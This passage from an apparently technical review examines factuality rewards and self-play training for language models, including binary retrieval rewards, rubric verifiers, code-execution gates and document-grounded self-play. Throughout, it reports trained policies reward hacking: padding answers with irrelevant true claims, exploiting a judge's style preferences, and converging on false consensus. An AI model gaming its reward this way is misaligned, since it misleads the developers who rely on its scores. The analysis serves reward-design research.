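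The all-or-nothing policy mostly learned to leave out incorrect claims. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions about famous and obscure subjects, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, largely because the policy declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. Correct answers also fell slightly, from 20% to about 18%. When Chen and colleagues told the policy to guess anyway, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not made it less able to answer the questions.

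For long answers, the evaluation counted a claim as a hallucination if the evidence didn't support it, whereas the reward let such claims pass. The policy therefore couldn't have achieved these results by replacing false claims with claims that no page mentions.

They also changed one part of the reward at a time. Converting VeriScore to pass or fail at a threshold of one half still reduced answer quality. Rewarding the share of claims that nothing contradicted led the policy to write true but less relevant statements. When the same judge saw the same evidence but gave a rating from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the judge's preference for certain styles. Giving a yes-or-no verdict and reading the whole answer therefore both seem to matter, at least in this setting.

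The reward alone did not protect the policy's other skills. With a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, the policy learned to write short, uninformative answers. A penalty three times as strong prevented this. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of the skill tests. They used the same tests to show that skills survived, so the result is less independent than it looks. Still, the VeriScore policy did worse, even though its training stopped at 1,000 steps, about half the usual length.

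### Filler in the reproducibility study

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods. They did not include the binary retrieval-augmented reward, but they did include FactGRPO, where they found a real case of the padding problem. With FactGRPO's published settings, the reward reduces to $S/(1+T)$ plus at most 0.1 for relevance, which a language model judges by comparing the answer with a reference response.

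When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one of the trained policies replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The reply scored 0.93 out of a maximum of 1 on the factuality term and 0 on the relevance term. In general, the average reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography.

This shows that the reward can be hacked, but their training run doesn't show a policy learning to hack it. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, the low end of the 36 to 46% range for methods that wrote long answers. The reward also hardly rose during training, which lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the published run. Chen and colleagues' experiment with uncontradicted claims is better evidence that a policy will learn to write true but irrelevant claims when doing so raises its reward.

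Amatya and colleagues also trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no substantial improvement over the untrained model. FactGRPO was originally reported to raise the share of supported claims in biographies from 25.9% to 47.1%, but in their run the share rose from 35.8% to 36.9%. They used smaller training budgets and trained each method once, so their results don't refute the original ones. Still, the discrepancy is large enough to justify waiting for an independent replication before relying on gains from any one factuality reward, including the all-or-nothing one.

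Using a relevance filter in the reward would remove the incentive to pad, but it would also withhold credit for many useful details. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels matched, they agreed with a language model on 99% of the claims it had kept as relevant, but on only 55% of those it had removed as irrelevant. This supports the earlier objection to SAFE's relevance step.

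### Searching for the criteria instead

A judge can also use search to find out what a good answer should contain. *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for policies that use a search engine themselves. The system searches for passages about the question, rewrites the query based on what it finds, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. A language model then extracts short factual statements from the passages, merges duplicates and marks each as vital or merely useful. These statements become the rubric. The reward is again a weighted average, in which vital statements count twice as much as useful ones and partial matches earn half credit.

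This rewards coverage, whereas FActScore and the all-or-nothing reward measure accuracy. Irrelevant filler adds nothing to the score because it matches no statement in the rubric. A false claim doesn't lower the score unless it takes the place of a required fact. Neither group tried combining the two approaches, but a developer could give the coverage score only to answers that the evidence doesn't contradict, which would penalise both omissions and false claims.

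The search happens before any answer exists, so the judge applies the same standard to every answer. The judge can also be small. Ma and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to imitate the labels of a larger model. On new questions, its F1 score rose from 0.58 to 0.72, close to the 0.74 of a model with 235 billion parameters. On long research reports, it scored only 0.57. These scores measure agreement with another model, and Ma and colleagues had not yet used the judge to train a policy.

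Other judges decide when they need a tool. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu et al., 2025) trains judges to write and run code as they compare answers. Running code is more reliable than searching the web for checking claims such as a word count or a sum. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a judge to gather evidence with outside tools before it chooses between long answers. Such a judge can follow up on an unclear result, which a fixed pipeline can't, but it can also stop searching too soon or look in the wrong place.

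The policy can also do part of the judge's work by citing its sources. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025), the policy receives a set of documents with each question. A statement earns 0.5 if it contains a known correct answer. It earns another 0.5 if the cited documents support it, and loses 0.5 if they don't. In a second stage, the policy also earns a reward for refusing when the documents don't contain the answer.

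On a score that combines correctness, citations and refusals, this improved models that reason before answering by an average of 11.5 points and models that answer directly by 7.0 points. But rewarding refusals didn't always teach the policy when to refuse. One Llama model went from answering 1–4% of the questions to answering all of them, including those that couldn't be answered from the documents.

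### What a search cannot settle

The label "not found" covers both false claims and true ones that the search missed. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. In their hand-labelled sample, VeriScore's verdicts were correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If a reward treats "not found" as false, the policy learns to avoid obscure facts even when it would state them correctly. If the reward treats "not found" as acceptable, as Chen and colleagues' does, the policy isn't penalized for inventing details that no page discusses.

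Sources can also be wrong, and a claim may look well supported because many sites have copied it. Sources can be out of date too. Ma and colleagues give the example of a question about the iPhone 17 Pro's camera, where searching a collection of older pages would return passages about earlier phones. Their system discards passages whose dates don't fit the question. When good sources disagree, an all-or-nothing judge may find a contradiction whichever side the answer takes, so the policy would score best by avoiding the subject or describing the disagreement.

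The policy's answer can influence which evidence the judge sees. If the answer claims that a herb cures a disease, a search for those words may mostly return pages that sell the herb. Zhou found similar anchoring in judges that saw the policy's answer first, but here the answer affects the evidence as well as the judge. Saving the pages in advance limits the problem, since the policy can't add new ones. However, Chen and colleagues still matched passages to the policy's answer. They also chose the pages by searching with an earlier model's reply, so the pages are less likely to contradict a claim on a point that reply didn't raise.

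For many questions, the evidence covers only part of what makes an answer correct. A document can confirm the formula for a bicarbonate deficit, but no document contains the dose for an invented patient who weighs 65 kg. Checking the dose requires a calculation, and deciding how much to give first requires medical judgement. An argument can also contain only true statements and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

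Evidence also can't show whether an explanation is clear or a story is worth reading. A developer who trains only on factual accuracy has to protect these qualities in some other way. Chen and colleagues relied on the penalty for drift, which preserves the original model's style but can't improve it. Improving it would also require a judge of quality, and the policy might then learn to raise that judge's scores without writing better.

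## In self-play, is it more important to check the tasks or the answers?

A search can show that an answer is wrong, but in self-play the question may also be flawed. If a proposer writes the bicarbonate question and leaves out the patient's weight, no dose is correct, and a judge that picks one rewards an arbitrary answer. A developer could therefore check the tasks, the answers or both. The clearest evidence on this choice comes from tasks about short computer programs, because running a program can check both the task and the answer.

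### A loop around a Python interpreter

*Absolute Zero* trained a model by self-play without any outside questions or answers. The model started from one program that returns its input unchanged. Each task combines a program, an input and the output that Python produces, and hides one of the three. The solver must predict the output, find any input that produces a given output, or write the program from a few examples and a short hint. Python then tests the written program on examples the solver hasn't seen.

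The interpreter filters the proposed programs and later grades the solver's answers. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts therefore gives the proposer a reward of 0.875.

This training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected questions scored 48.6. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points. Qwen models tend to improve under almost any reward, which may explain part of Qwen's gain.

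Leaving the proposer untrained lowered performance by 1.4 points, so rewarding it for hard tasks helped only a little. Every run kept the interpreter's checks on both tasks and answers, so the results don't show which check is necessary. They do show that a valid task can be useless. When asked to build programs out of earlier ones, the model often wrote a program that just called the old one and returned its result.

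### Seven runs with and without a gate

In May 2026, Pu and colleagues separated the two checks, using Qwen3-4B-Base and only the output-prediction task. With the task gate on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any proposal entered if the code could parse it.

They also varied both rewards. The solver earned its reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other answers. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed its program would give.

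They repeated the experiment in a toy language that the model had not seen before. The language has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and an expression such as MAX(ADD(x, 1), y) always gives the same whole number for the same values of x and y.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python accuracy | Toy-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
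| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

On Python, the gate mattered far more than the rewards. With the gate, accuracy rose about fivefold even when neither reward used a true output, and rewarding the solver for true outputs added only about four points. Without the gate, every run ended below 1% accuracy. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward they tested is enough without one.

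The toy-language results contradict the second half of that conclusion. Without a gate, solvers rewarded for true outputs ended at 50% and 58%, too close to the starting 53% to tell apart on a test of 150 expressions. Solvers rewarded for agreement fell well below 53%. Checking the answers therefore prevented the collapse, although the model didn't clearly learn anything.

Pu and colleagues reply that the toy interpreter acts as a hidden gate because it can't produce an ambiguous output. That may explain why true-output rewards stayed usable, but the interpreter can't fully replace the gate, since it didn't protect the solvers rewarded for agreement. The toy-language gate also rejected expressions that fail on some inputs, for example by dividing by zero.

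The claim that a gate is sufficient rests on three combinations of rewards. With the gate on, Pu and colleagues never tested the fourth, which rewards the proposer on claimed outputs and the solver on true ones. They also report only one result per setting, with no measure of how much repeat runs would differ.

Pu and colleagues say true-output rewards failed on Python because the pool filled with programs that have no stable output. For example, the order in which Python prints a set of words can change from one run to the next, so an answer key taken from one run is arbitrary. This explains why the solver would stop learning, but not why its accuracy fell from 14% to below 1%. Uninformative verdicts left accuracy near its starting point in Rad and colleagues' experiment. The bad tasks probably reinforced some wrong habit, but Pu and colleagues don't identify one.

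### Why bad tasks can earn the most agreement

Suppose a program prints 12, and the solver gives 16 answers, of which nine are 12, five are 13 and two are 14. The reward for each answer is the fraction of the 16 answers that match it, so the average reward is (9² + 5² + 2²)/16², or 0.43. Now suppose another program crashes and all 16 answers are "None". Each answer gets a reward of 1, the highest possible, although the task has no correct answer.

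GRPO compares answers only within a task, so the higher average doesn't by itself push the solver towards broken programs. The damage more likely comes from updates made before the samples all agree. A broken program has no correct answer for them to converge on, so training reinforces whichever stock answer the model already gives most often. The model uses the same weights for every task, so this habit can spread to clean programs.

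Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy. In the Python runs without a gate, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver almost always agreed with itself but was almost never right.

### How much leakage the loop tolerated

They then let a fixed share of the programs that failed the Python gate's check through. Neither reward used true outputs in these runs. With 5% of the failed programs admitted, the gap between reward and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new output-prediction tasks fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Accuracy was still 65.1% with 20% admitted, but dropped to 0.4% with 40%.

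The problem therefore showed in the training data well before it showed in the test scores. Even the collapse was not visible in a broader average over several kinds of test. At 40% leakage, that average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, so a developer might have concluded that training was harmless but ineffective. The strict gate had raised the same average to 61.9%.

A developer can see this early warning only with a hidden check like Zhou's exact match, which needs correct answers for at least some training tasks.

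The thresholds are hard to apply elsewhere because they measure the share of failed programs that are admitted, while the share of bad tasks in the pool also depends on how many proposals fail. If half of all proposals fail and 5% of those failures are admitted, they make up about 5% of the admitted tasks. If 90% fail, the same admission rate raises their share to 31%.

A 5% leak isn't clearly safe either. In one run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through. By step 450, accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% under the strict gate, although the same leak from the start had lowered accuracy by less than a point. These are single runs, so the difference may be chance, but a developer shouldn't count on the smaller loss.

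A gate that admits every good program and 40% of the bad ones has a Youden's index of 0.6. When the questions are fixed, an answer judge with the same index would normally only slow learning. In self-play, the admitted tasks also influence what the proposer writes next, and Pu and colleagues think this is why self-play tolerates less error.

### Does a better-informed proposer speed up the collapse?

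Pu and colleagues also report what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, the Python run collapsed in fewer steps if the proposer's reward used true outputs. They argue that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to reach a false consensus.

This is hard to reconcile with their other explanation, that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. The gated runs trained only on programs with stable outputs, and they didn't collapse. On the toy language, the run whose proposer used true outputs also ended with higher accuracy than the other, 38% against 18%. Final accuracy doesn't measure speed, but this result doesn't support the claim. The only evidence for it is a single pair of Python runs that both ended below 1%.

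The proposer's reward formula suggests another possible cause. It has no exception for tasks that the solver never gets right, so a program without a stable output can earn the proposer the full reward. *Absolute Zero* gives the proposer no reward for such tasks. A proposer judged on its claimed outputs can earn the same reward more easily by writing a clean program and claiming a false output. Pu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. In any case, with the gate on, a proposer rewarded on true outputs did no visible harm.

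### Good tasks with wrong answers

A gate can establish that a task has a stable answer, but it doesn't ensure that the solver learns that answer. Python rounds 54.5 to 54, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. On programs whose output depends on this rule, Qwen3-4B-Base gave the ordinary rounding answer, such as 55, in 61% of samples. These programs would pass Pu and colleagues' gate, but a majority vote would usually reward the wrong answer.

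Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, tested what it takes to correct such mistakes. Their model wrote programs, tried to predict the outputs, and trained on its own solutions that matched an answer key. All the programs had to run. When Python supplied the key, the rounding mistake fell to 4% in both runs. When the model's own stated outputs served as the key, it ended at 67% and 42% in the two runs. In control runs that never trained on programs affected by the mistake, it ended at 37% and 56%. So checking the answers mattered a great deal for this particular error, which could easily go unnoticed in an overall accuracy figure like Pu and colleagues' 67%.

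Running the program is also a poor check when the task is in words and the same model writes the program. Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned the model to read "at most n" as "less than n", then had it write one-sentence tasks with code to solve them. In the first round of one run, they could check 431 tasks on this phrase, and every program ran but gave an output that followed the misreading. Training on those outputs never raised the share of correct answers above 3%. When the original model, which didn't have the misreading, wrote the code for the answer key, that share reached 23 to 58% after three rounds. This is a best case, because the researchers knew in advance which model didn't have the error.

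Even correct answers to valid tasks taught the model a partly wrong rule. The lists in the tasks almost always contained the limit itself. After the correction, when a list didn't contain the limit, the model often counted the next value above it as well. Chauhan and colleagues then asked the model for tasks without the limit in the list, but it wrote none in 2,061 checkable attempts. It often reworded the task instead, for example by adding that the limit "does not count". Their automatic filter misclassified some of these as tasks without the limit in the list, because it compared two answer keys and didn't check the lists.

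### A gate where no program can run the task

A judge of tasks can still help when answer checks are perfect. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks every proof. When the proposer was rewarded only for difficulty, it eventually wrote long statements joined by "or". Such statements made up over 80% of its theorems, compared with under 10% of the real ones. They gave the solver more to train on but didn't help it as much with the real theorems.

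To prevent this, a frozen copy of the starting model scored each task for clarity and for relevance to a real unsolved theorem, and the proposer's reward was multiplied by that score. The projected share of theorems solved in the long run was 67.1% with the score and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point difference is small, though it is above the 1.1 points below which Bailey and colleagues treat differences with caution.

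This is a softer control than a gate because a poor task lowers the proposer's reward but can still enter training. It also used outside information, since the targets were real theorems and the researchers had revised the scoring prompt to penalise flaws they found by reading generated problems.

Pu and colleagues' gate establishes that a task is well formed and that its answer is stable. Simple rules can partly check whether a task is well formed. For example, a rule for bicarbonate questions could require a weight, a base deficit and a time period. *WIST* (2026) has a proposer write questions and answers from a web page that the solver can't see, and discards those that are malformed or that a program couldn't mark. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains models to carry out long tasks in software, requires any application or object in a task description to appear in the proposer's recorded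 attempt. The share of proposals that passed its filter rose from about 45% to 80% during training, but this alone can't show whether the tasks improved or just complied better with the filter.

The second requirement is harder to replace. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes a method that keeps checkable tasks when the model's answers to them agree, and uses a model of human preferences to filter the rest. The agreement check can admit a task on which the model always makes the same mistake. Asking one judge twice whether a question is answerable has a similar weakness, because the second verdict, unlike a second run of a Python program, mostly tests consistency.

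A source document helps because the judge can check that it contains the information the answer needs. Kwan and colleagues' gate partly does this, but it still depends on a model's verdict. A proposer rewarded when its tasks pass a model-based gate could learn to write convincing but unanswerable tasks, just as Zhou's policy learned to write wrong answers that several judges accepted.

Pu and colleagues tested only gates that run code, so their leakage thresholds are of little use in deciding how strict a model-based gate must be. A developer could estimate a model-based gate's leakage by having two qualified people separately answer a sample of admitted tasks, using the tasks' sources, and comparing their answers. If two clinicians can't agree on an acceptable range of doses for a vignette, the gate probably should have rejected that vignette.

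## Can self-play on open-ended questions be tied to documents?

Self-play on open-ended questions can be tied to documents by letting the proposer read a text that the solver never sees. The proposer writes a task from the text, and the answer key or rubric comes from the same text. The solver has to recall, work out or search for what the text contains. A code interpreter can't confirm that an essay question has a good answer, but a document can help confirm it. The document is available before the task is written, whereas a judge that searches looks for evidence after an answer exists.

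Without a source document, the proposer and the solver share knowledge and mistakes. The proposer can only ask about what the model already believes, and the answer key repeats any false belief.

### Short answers from a hidden page

*SPICE* trained one model in both roles on 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical and half general. For each document, the proposer writes a multiple-choice question or one with a short answer, and takes the correct answer from the text. The solver answers eight times from memory, and a rule-based checker compares each answer with the key. If the solver is right with frequency $p$, the proposer's reward is

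$$\exp\left(-\frac{(p(1-p)-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right).$$

This gives 1 when four of the eight answers are right, 0.82 when two are, and 0.04 when none or all are. The proposer receives a penalty of 0.1 for a badly formatted question.

The questions became harder as training went on. The proposer first used a page about the solar system to write a question about the Moon's diameter, which is given on the page. Later it wrote one about an alien moon that exactly covers a star the size of the Sun, with the distance to the star as the answer. The solver can calculate this from a ratio. But the correct option, 149.6 million km, is also the real distance from the Earth to the Sun, so a solver could pick it from memory.

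These are average scores on 11 maths and reasoning benchmarks. R-Zero is a self-play method that uses no documents and takes majority votes as its answer key:

| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | *SPICE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

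In a direct test, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.9 after training with the documents and 40.7 after training without them. The documents helped, but about 60% of the gain remained without them. Comparing document types gives clearer evidence that their content matters. The model averaged 37.0 on general reasoning and 44.4 on maths when trained with only the general documents, compared with 29.8 and 53.4 when trained with only the mathematical ones.

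The paper also compares its difficulty reward with simpler ones and reports 40.7 for the reward that Absolute Zero uses. But the scores in that row match those of the separate Absolute Zero baseline on all 11 benchmarks, so the row probably doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

One weakness of the method is that nothing checks whether the answer key is correct. A question counts as valid if a program can parse it, even if the proposer has misread the page. The difficulty reward discourages keys that the solver never matches, but it can encourage ambiguous questions. If a question has two defensible options and the solver picks each half the time, the proposer earns the full reward.

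### Starting from the answer

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the risk of a wrong answer key by giving the proposer a known answer, such as a person's name, to start from. The proposer searches for facts about the answer and writes a question that leads to it. Simple rules discard questions that contain the answer or that the proposer wrote without searching.

The model then tries to answer the question from the pages the proposer found, without searching. Only questions it answers correctly enter training, where the solver has to find the evidence itself. A language model checks whether the solver's answer means the same as the known answer, and the proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate.

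A proposer can still pass this check with a bad question. If it has found five biographies, it can ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The five pages contain the answer, but a solver with all of Wikipedia cannot tell which five people the question refers to. Lu and colleagues therefore mix unrelated pages into the check, so that a question has to identify its subject more precisely to pass.

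They tested the check on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first row below averages their scores for the untrained model:

| Training | General questions | Questions needing several facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Self-play without the check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with the proposer's pages only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with four unrelated pages added | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with seven unrelated pages added | 57.8 | 35.9 |

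Self-play without the check barely improved the model, even though every question came with a correct answer from outside. This is good evidence that a known answer helps little if the question doesn't lead to it. The advantage of adding exactly four unrelated pages is less certain, because Lu and colleagues chose that number using the same benchmarks, and adding a single page gave 36.9 on the harder questions.

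They call the method unsupervised, but the answers come from public training sets, so people had already chosen facts worth asking about. *SearchMaster* (2026) points out that relying on a list of answers also limits which tasks the proposer can set. It contrasts this with Dr. Zero, whose proposer writes questions directly from its own searches.

### A rubric from the hidden document

Kwan and colleagues extended the idea to tasks that have no short answer. In their method, SCOPE, the proposer starts from a Wikipedia article, runs one to three searches and writes a task that calls for a long explanation, a summary, a plan or a formal piece of writing. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, turns the documents into three to five one-sentence criteria. The solver's score is the share of these criteria that its answer meets.

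One article was about El Faro, a cargo ship that sank in a hurricane in 2015. After three rounds of training, the proposer asked whether the sinking was unavoidable or preventable. It had found a page about the official investigation, in which investigators blamed the captain's decision to sail towards the storm and noted open hatches and unrepaired damage. A rubric based on that page can require those findings, and the solver has to search for them.

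The judge checks each task for a clear subject and for relevance to the article. The relevance check is weak because it tests only whether the topics match, not whether the documents contain an answer. Keeping only tasks with average scores between 0.2 and 0.8 probably also removes some faulty rubrics, such as one that every answer satisfies.

To stop the solver from gaining reward through length, Kwan and colleagues multiply the rubric score by a factor that depends on the answer's length. It is 1 up to 1,024 tokens and 0.05 from 2,048 tokens. For a length $n$ in between, it is

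$$L(n) = 0.05 + 0.475\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi(n-1024)}{1024}\right).$$

An answer of 1,536 tokens keeps 52.5% of its score. If it meets all five criteria, it gets 0.525, less than the 0.6 that a 1,000-token answer gets for meeting three. Small additional rewards for using the right format and for searching don't depend on length.

### What the scores can support

Kwan and colleagues compared self-play with ordinary GRPO on about 9,000 curated prompts, many with rubrics from stronger models. The same frozen judge graded both. These are averages over eight open-ended benchmarks and seven sets of short factual questions:

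| Model | Open-ended: before | Curated prompts | Self-play | Short questions: before | Curated prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 45.9 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 54.0 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

On open-ended tasks, the two methods differ by at most 1.6 points, so they are best treated as about equal. That is still notable because self-play needed no one to write prompts or rubrics. The gains were largest on research tasks, at about 11 points, and smallest on benchmarks of everyday help, at about 3.

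A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored all the open-ended benchmarks, and Kwan and colleagues report no human ratings. Some of the gains could therefore come from changes that raise a model's scores without making the answers better to human readers. Training was also short. The solver received 60 updates, 20 in each of three rounds, whereas the policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' study improved for about 250 steps against its weak judge before getting worse. Kwan and colleagues extended training to six rounds only for Qwen3-8B. Its average rose to 44.8, but the gain per round shrank to 0.4 points.

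The short questions provide stronger evidence because they have known answers, although a model still judged whether the solver's answers matched them. Some of that improvement comes from learning to use the search tool, since the models learned the multi-step search format in round one. To see what changed later, Kwan and colleagues paired the round-one solver's searches with the round-three solver's answers, and vice versa. On HotpotQA, where a question requires linking several facts, better searching added 3.6 points and better use of the results added 0.9. On HealthBench, better searching added 0.4 points and better use of the results added 1.3.

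These scores may not reveal a weakness in the rubrics. The frozen model is instructed to write only positive criteria, so an answer loses nothing for a false claim unless the claim displaces a required fact. The length penalty should limit the rise in false claims that Mahmoud and colleagues saw, but Kwan and colleagues didn't count false claims.

Higher scores from a model judge also don't prove that the documents were necessary. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used no documents. Their proposer wrote instructions for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and a reward model trained on preferences scored the replies. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model won 40.6% of comparisons against the original, and a model trained on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%. Because ties are possible, the original would win about a third of comparisons against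 itself.

That loop was less constrained. After 1,000 iterations, one of the proposer's tasks was to build a submarine that dives to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. With another reward model, some runs ended in nonsense. In one common failure, the solver answered most requests in Python. Kuba and colleagues fixed this by adding a quality score from the original model, based on seven yes-or-no criteria. The criteria cover clarity, completeness and style, but not whether the reply is true.

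### What kept the document-based loop working

Kwan and colleagues tested their method on Qwen3-8B, removing one part at a time. After three rounds, the full method scored 43.1. Without the two checks on tasks, the score was 37.4, slightly below the untrained model's 37.7. The proposer, which is rewarded when the solver gets middling scores, had learned to produce those scores with generic tasks that ignored the article.

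Removing the length penalty lowered the final score further, to 32.8. The solver's answers grew longer until it shortened its reasoning to make room for them, and training collapsed. Both versions had performed about as well as the full method through the second round, so a shorter experiment would not have shown the decline.

The proposer also had to keep learning. When Kwan and colleagues froze it after the first round, the solver improved by only 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 points when both roles trained. The solver's average rubric score rose to 0.71 on the frozen proposer's tasks but stayed near 0.5 when the proposer kept training. The proposer's early tasks had often asked for facts that the article stated directly, such as the name of the hurricane that sank El Faro. Lu and colleagues saw a similar stall with a fixed proposer. Their solver soon succeeded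 on about 90% of the proposer's tasks, and its benchmark average reached 44.2, compared with 49.5 when the proposer also trained.

Kwan and colleagues also repeated the second round of solver training while separately varying the sizes of the model that wrote the rubric and the model that graded with it. Varying the grader between 4 and 32 billion parameters changed the final score by at most 0.7 points. Compared with an 8-billion-parameter rubric writer, a 4-billion one lowered the score by 2.8 points, while a 32-billion one raised it by only 0.5.

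The rubrics suggest why. The document grounds the reward only if the rubric includes facts from it. When the task was to summarise a businessman's plans for an arena and a basketball team, the smallest model wrote criteria such as "Identifies key events and motivations", which almost any answer on the topic would satisfy. The 8-billion-parameter model's criteria required answers to mention the $150 million arena project and the $125,000 purchase of the team.

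This agrees with Dash and colleagues' finding that the quality of a checklist mattered more than the judge's errors. But the solver had only 20 updates in which to find a weak grader's mistakes, so a small grader might not be safe in a longer training run. None of these experiments took the document away from the rubric writer, which would test more directly whether the hidden facts matter. The drop with vague rubrics is only indirect evidence that they do.

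### Information that the solver can still learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer a reason why a loop would stall when its tasks stop changing. They argue that self-play lasts only while it keeps producing patterns that the solver hasn't learned but could, and that more data or harder tasks are not enough.

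Suppose a solver must predict the outputs of three sets of programs. In the first, every output is 7, so there is almost nothing to learn. In the second, each output is a coin toss, which the solver cannot learn to predict. In the third, the outputs follow Python's rule for rounding halves, which the solver may not know but can learn from examples, so only this set contains much *learnable information*.

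The formal version describes data $X$ with the model $P$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is how unpredictable the data remain under the model. Liu and colleagues interpret the first term's value at the minimum as the amount of learnable structure and the second's as noise. $P$ must also stay within limits on parameters and computation, so a large model can find a pattern in data that look random to a small one.

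By this account, self-play can work for a while without outside information. For example, multiplying two primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard. A proposer can therefore write factoring problems with a reliable answer key, and the solver can learn from them even though the model already had everything needed to write them. But if the numbers are too large for the solver, the answers are effectively random to it, and once it has learned the method, it learns little from more problems of the same kind.

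Documents bring in new material, but Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed collection isn't enough, because the loop eventually retrains on the same content. They want the proposer to choose new sources based on what the solver gets wrong. They class *SPICE* among the methods with this limit, but also cite it as evidence that unchanging documents can support increasingly demanding questions. The *SPICE* experiments can't settle whether a fixed collection is enough, because each document came up only a few times in training.

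Liu and colleagues' experiments are small. In self-play on coding tasks like those of Absolute Zero, the estimated amount of learnable information fluctuated from round to round instead of rising. Stronger proposers produced more of it, while larger solvers found more up to a point and then less. They acknowledge that the measure is new, has had little validation and can't replace task accuracy.

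Kwan and colleagues use the argument to justify hiding the document. With $d$ for the document, $q$ for the task and $\mathcal{G}$ for the rubric, they require

$$I(q;d)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(\mathcal{G};d\mid q)>0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The first condition says that the task depends on the document. The second says that the rubric contains something from the document that the task doesn't give away. A generic task fails the first, and a rubric that only restates the task fails the second.

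Neither quantity involves the solver, though, so a fact the solver already remembers counts as much as one it has to find. The two conditions also don't require the rubric to be right. A rubric writer that consistently misreads dates would satisfy both, and the solver could learn the error as readily as Chauhan and colleagues' model learned from answer keys that misread "at most n".

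## Do self-generated tasks drift toward what is easy to check?

As training goes on, a proposer may write more and more tasks that are valid and have correct answers but teach the solver nothing. It may favour tasks that the checker can settle, repeat a few patterns in different words, or make tasks difficult in ways that don't matter outside the training loop. Experiments in mathematics have measured the repetition and the artificial difficulty. The drift toward checkable tasks follows from simple arithmetic, but there is very little direct evidence of it.

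### How a filter changes the mix of tasks

Suppose half of a proposer's tasks are open-ended, and the filter admits 10% of those and 80% of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposals it admits 50 open-ended tasks and 400 others, so the training pool is 11% open-ended. If the proposer then learns to propose tasks in the same proportions as the pool, the next pool is about 1.5% open-ended. Each round divides the ratio of open-ended to other tasks by eight. This can happen even if every rejection is justified, for example because there is no reliable way to mark the answer.

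Real proposers follow a reward instead of copying the pool, but the reward can push the same way. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained a proposer and a solver from one starting model without any outside tasks or answers. The solver answers each question several times. If $s$ is the share of its answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns

$$\min(s,\,1-s)$$

minus a penalty for repetition. The reward peaks at 0.5, when half the answers agree. Now suppose a question asks for an explanation and the solver writes ten, each worded differently. No two answers match, so $s$ is 0.1. The proposer earns at most 0.1, and the filter drops the question because it requires an agreement of at least 0.3. A perfectly good essay question therefore looks the same as a hopelessly confused maths problem.

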